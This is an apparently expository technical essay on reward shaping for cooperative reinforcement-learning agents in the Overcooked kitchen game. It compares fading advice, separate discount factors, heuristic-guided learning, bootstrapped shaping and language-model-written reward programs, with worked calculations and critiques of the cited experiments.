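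A rule that prefers the option with the higher return so far can settle on one too early. Satsangi and Behboudian showed this on a 20-by-20 grid where reaching the main goal earned 100 points, but the advice led to a closer exit worth only 5. Because the agent reached that exit fairly quickly, a rule that mostly chose the better option so far kept following the advice. Their more elaborate method, UPIES, forecasts how much each option will improve. It found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice.

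The forecasts assume that an option's expected return never falls as the agent uses it more, and that using one option doesn't affect the other. Satsangi and Behboudian, who tested only single learners, call these assumptions strong. The assumptions would be harder to defend in a team, where a partner's learning can lower a cook's return even if the cook hasn't changed. If two cooks decided separately whether to follow advice, each cook's results would also depend on the other's choice.

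Lazy PIES needs neither assumption, but an unlucky early episode can make it discard good advice. If the agent delivers nothing with or without the advice, both averages stay at zero and the advice remains. This helps if the advice eventually leads to soup, but if it leads to the dish loop, the cooks waste half their episodes on it.

### Giving stage rewards a shorter horizon

Repeated stage rewards do less harm if the agent discounts them more heavily than deliveries. Suppose that the kitchen discounts deliveries at 0.99 but dish, onion and soup rewards at 0.9. The unguarded dish loop then has a value of

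3 × 0.81 / 0.19 = 12.8,

or 25.6 if both cooks repeat it. Making a soup every 40 steps is worth 40.7, nearly all of it from deliveries. Soup-making is now the better choice without any fade, and a cook still receives 3 points immediately when it places an onion.

The separate discount factors have to be low enough that looping doesn't earn more than making soup. By the same calculation, one looping cook earns more than the pair does by making soup if the stage discount is above about 0.97. If both cooks loop, the threshold is about 0.935.

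In their simulated soccer game, Liu and colleagues gave each kind of reward its own discount factor and used match results, rather than hand-tuning, to determine which discount factors spread through a population of 32 agents. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could copy that agent's network and settings, including the discount factors, with random changes to the settings.

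The agents came to discount the reward for running towards the ball more heavily once they had learned to move. They planned further and further ahead when pursuing the reward for sending the ball towards the opponent's goal, as they did for actual goals. This suggests that dense rewards don't all need a short horizon. Moving the ball forward is closely connected to scoring, while running towards the ball is mainly useful for a beginner.

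The population reduced the penalty for conceding a goal almost to zero early on, then raised it towards the end. The agents first learned to score and later to defend. A schedule that only lowers weights could not have raised the penalty again.

Separate discounts made learning faster. Agents with them reached a goal difference of 0.2 against a fixed set of opponents after 15 billion steps, compared with 35 billion for agents without separate discounts. Their final score against these opponents was lower, but they had the highest rating in a tournament among all the trained agents, so the choice of opponents affects which version looks better.

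Different discount factors can also make an agent's preferences change during an episode. At the start, a dish pickup 50 steps away is worth 0.015 points at a discount factor of 0.9, while a delivery at the same distance, with a higher discount factor, is worth 12.1. Once the pickup is immediately available, it is worth the full 3 points. A cook may therefore abandon a plan that looked best earlier, even though it has learned nothing new about the kitchen.

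### Lengthening the horizon as the advice fades

Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the horizon of the whole task. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the return that the agent can earn from state s. The agent trains on

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

and discounts future rewards by λγ instead of γ. When λ is 0, it looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. As λ rises to 1, the heuristic disappears and the agent plans over the full horizon. With γ at 0.99, a common rule of thumb puts this horizon at about 9 steps when λ is 0.9, 50 when it is 0.99 and 100 when it is 1.

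The method is closely related to potential-based shaping. Adding λγh(s′) − h(s) to the reward would leave the best policy unchanged, because λγ is the discount that the agent actually uses. The total then becomes

r + γh(s′) − h(s).

This is the ordinary shaped reward with h as the potential, except that the agent learns from it with a shorter horizon. If h equals the optimal value V*, the best action in every state has an expected reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then find the best policy at any λ.

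With an imperfect heuristic, the mismatch between the discount factors can reward the agent for going in a loop. Suppose h is 3 when a cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.9. In the ordinary shaped form, picking up the dish earns 2.97 points. Putting it down one step later loses 3 points, or 2.67 after discounting at 0.891. Each round of picking up and putting down the dish therefore gains about 0.3 points, and this gain shrinks to zero only as λ approaches 1. The method also still needs a schedule, because the designer has to decide how quickly λ rises.

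### Using the critic as the potential

Bootstrapped reward shaping, which Adamczyk and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses ηV(s) as the potential, where V is the agent's current value estimate and η sets the strength of the shaping. The designer doesn't have to decide which stages are promising, because the potential changes as the agent learns.

If learning settles down, the result is easy to calculate. Potential-based shaping lowers the optimal value of each state by its potential, so

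V = V* − ηV, and therefore V = V* / (1 + η).

With η at 0.5, every value ends up at two thirds of its original size. As with any fixed potential, the best policy doesn't change.

Learning has to settle for this to hold, however, and a large η can prevent it. For a table of values that the algorithm updates in full sweeps, a simple sufficient condition is

η < (1 − γ) / (1 + γ).

With γ = 0.99, this limits η to about 0.005. Soup-making is worth 40.4 points in deliveries, so the potential would be only about 0.2 points. Larger values may work in practice, but this condition doesn't guarantee that they will.

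Bootstrapping also helps little before the team delivers its first soup, because a critic that predicts zero everywhere gives a potential of zero everywhere. After a few deliveries, it could help by favouring states that led to one. A team that needs stage rewards to deliver anything would still need other guidance at the start.

### Letting deliveries choose the stage rewards

A designer can also compare several complete sets of stage rewards by training a team with each. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write the rewards for Overcooked as short programs, which could give the two cooks different rewards for the same step. An automatic check limited the size of the rewards and rejected programs that didn't run properly.

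The language model wrote four programs in each of two rounds. Urgun and Gungor trained a new team with each valid program and ranked the programs by sparse return alone. A program that encouraged the dish loop would therefore score zero, however many stage rewards its team collected. Before the second round, the language model received the results and some measurements of how the cooks had behaved.

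One of these measurements compares the stage rewards that each cook collects. For two cooks with totals S₁ and S₂, it is

|S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|).

With the usual individual rewards in Forced Coordination, one cook earns 3 stage points per soup and the other earns 14, an imbalance of 11/17, or about 0.65. In Urgun and Gungor's experiment, the imbalance in this kitchen fell substantially between rounds. The later programs apparently gave more guidance to the cook that had been earning little.

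The sparse returns over 200-step episodes were as follows:

| Kitchen | Deliveries as the only reward | Selected program, first round | Selected program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 |

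The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across test episodes, not across training runs. Urgun and Gungor don't report the number of training seeds, so the effect of selection is hard to judge. If a program led to successful learning in only one run out of three, the best of four runs would still succeed about 80% of the time, and would look much better than a single run without stage rewards. Retraining the selected programs with new seeds would show how much of the gain comes from the programs themselves.

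The comparison also lacks the ordinary hand-written rewards of 3, 3 and 5 points, so it doesn't show that a language model writes better stage rewards than a person. It does support adding stage rewards in these kitchens. The experiment doesn't test fading either, because the weight on the stage rewards stayed constant.

The first column seems to show that beginners can learn to make soup from delivery rewards alone, at least in Cramped Room. But these kitchens were probably easier than the standard game. A return of 188 is 9.4 soups. At 20 steps each, cooking them in the kitchen's only pot would take 188 of the 200 steps, leaving 12 for filling the pot and everything else. Faster cooking or simpler soups would explain the score and also make the first delivery easier to discover by chance.

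### When every agent learns its own shaping

Choosing one program for the whole team requires someone to measure the team's results and retrain the agents. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tests a system without this central selection. Each agent trains a small network along with its policy, and the network produces an additional reward from that agent's observations and actions.

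The task was Simple Spread, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Akella trained each method for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, with three random seeds:

| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns its own shaping | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |
| PPO with a shared critic | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |

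The shared critic receives the whole state during training. Akella concludes that learned shaping cannot make up for the lack of central coordination, because each agent's partners keep changing and no agent observes enough to estimate its own contribution.

The large gap between the shared critic and the other two methods is hard to interpret. Akella defines the task's reward as a negative sum of distances, minus penalties for collisions, so it can't be positive. A score of 1.92 therefore seems to include the bonuses Akella added for being near or covering landmarks. The supposedly best team also covered the fewest landmarks, which is odd because the task is to cover them.

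The comparison with independent PPO is more informative. Learned shaping scored about 1 point lower, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.421). The experiment found no benefit from learning a separate shaping reward for each agent, but it used three seeds, one task and one network design, so it can't establish a fundamental limit.

### Measured results and exact guarantees

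The methods that respond to results generally lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. BiPaRS may end up giving a positive weight to a reward that changes the best policy. Urgun and Gungor discard programs that lead to poor teams, but the program they keep may still favour a policy that delivers slightly less soup than the best one. Bootstrapped shaping keeps the guarantee if learning converges, but it doesn't compare potentials by the return they produce.

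Bahrpeyma finds the same division in a review of twelve families of adaptive reward methods. No reviewed method that adds to the task's reward both selects the shaping by measured return and preserves exact optimality. This does not prove that doing both is impossible.

Combining these approaches seems possible, at least across separate training runs. A language model could write potential functions instead of reward programs, and the designer could train a team with each and keep the one whose team delivers the most soup. Each potential would leave the best policy unchanged as long as it was zero at the end of an episode. Adjusting the potential within a run is harder, because the potential would depend on the team's past results as well as on the state of the kitchen.
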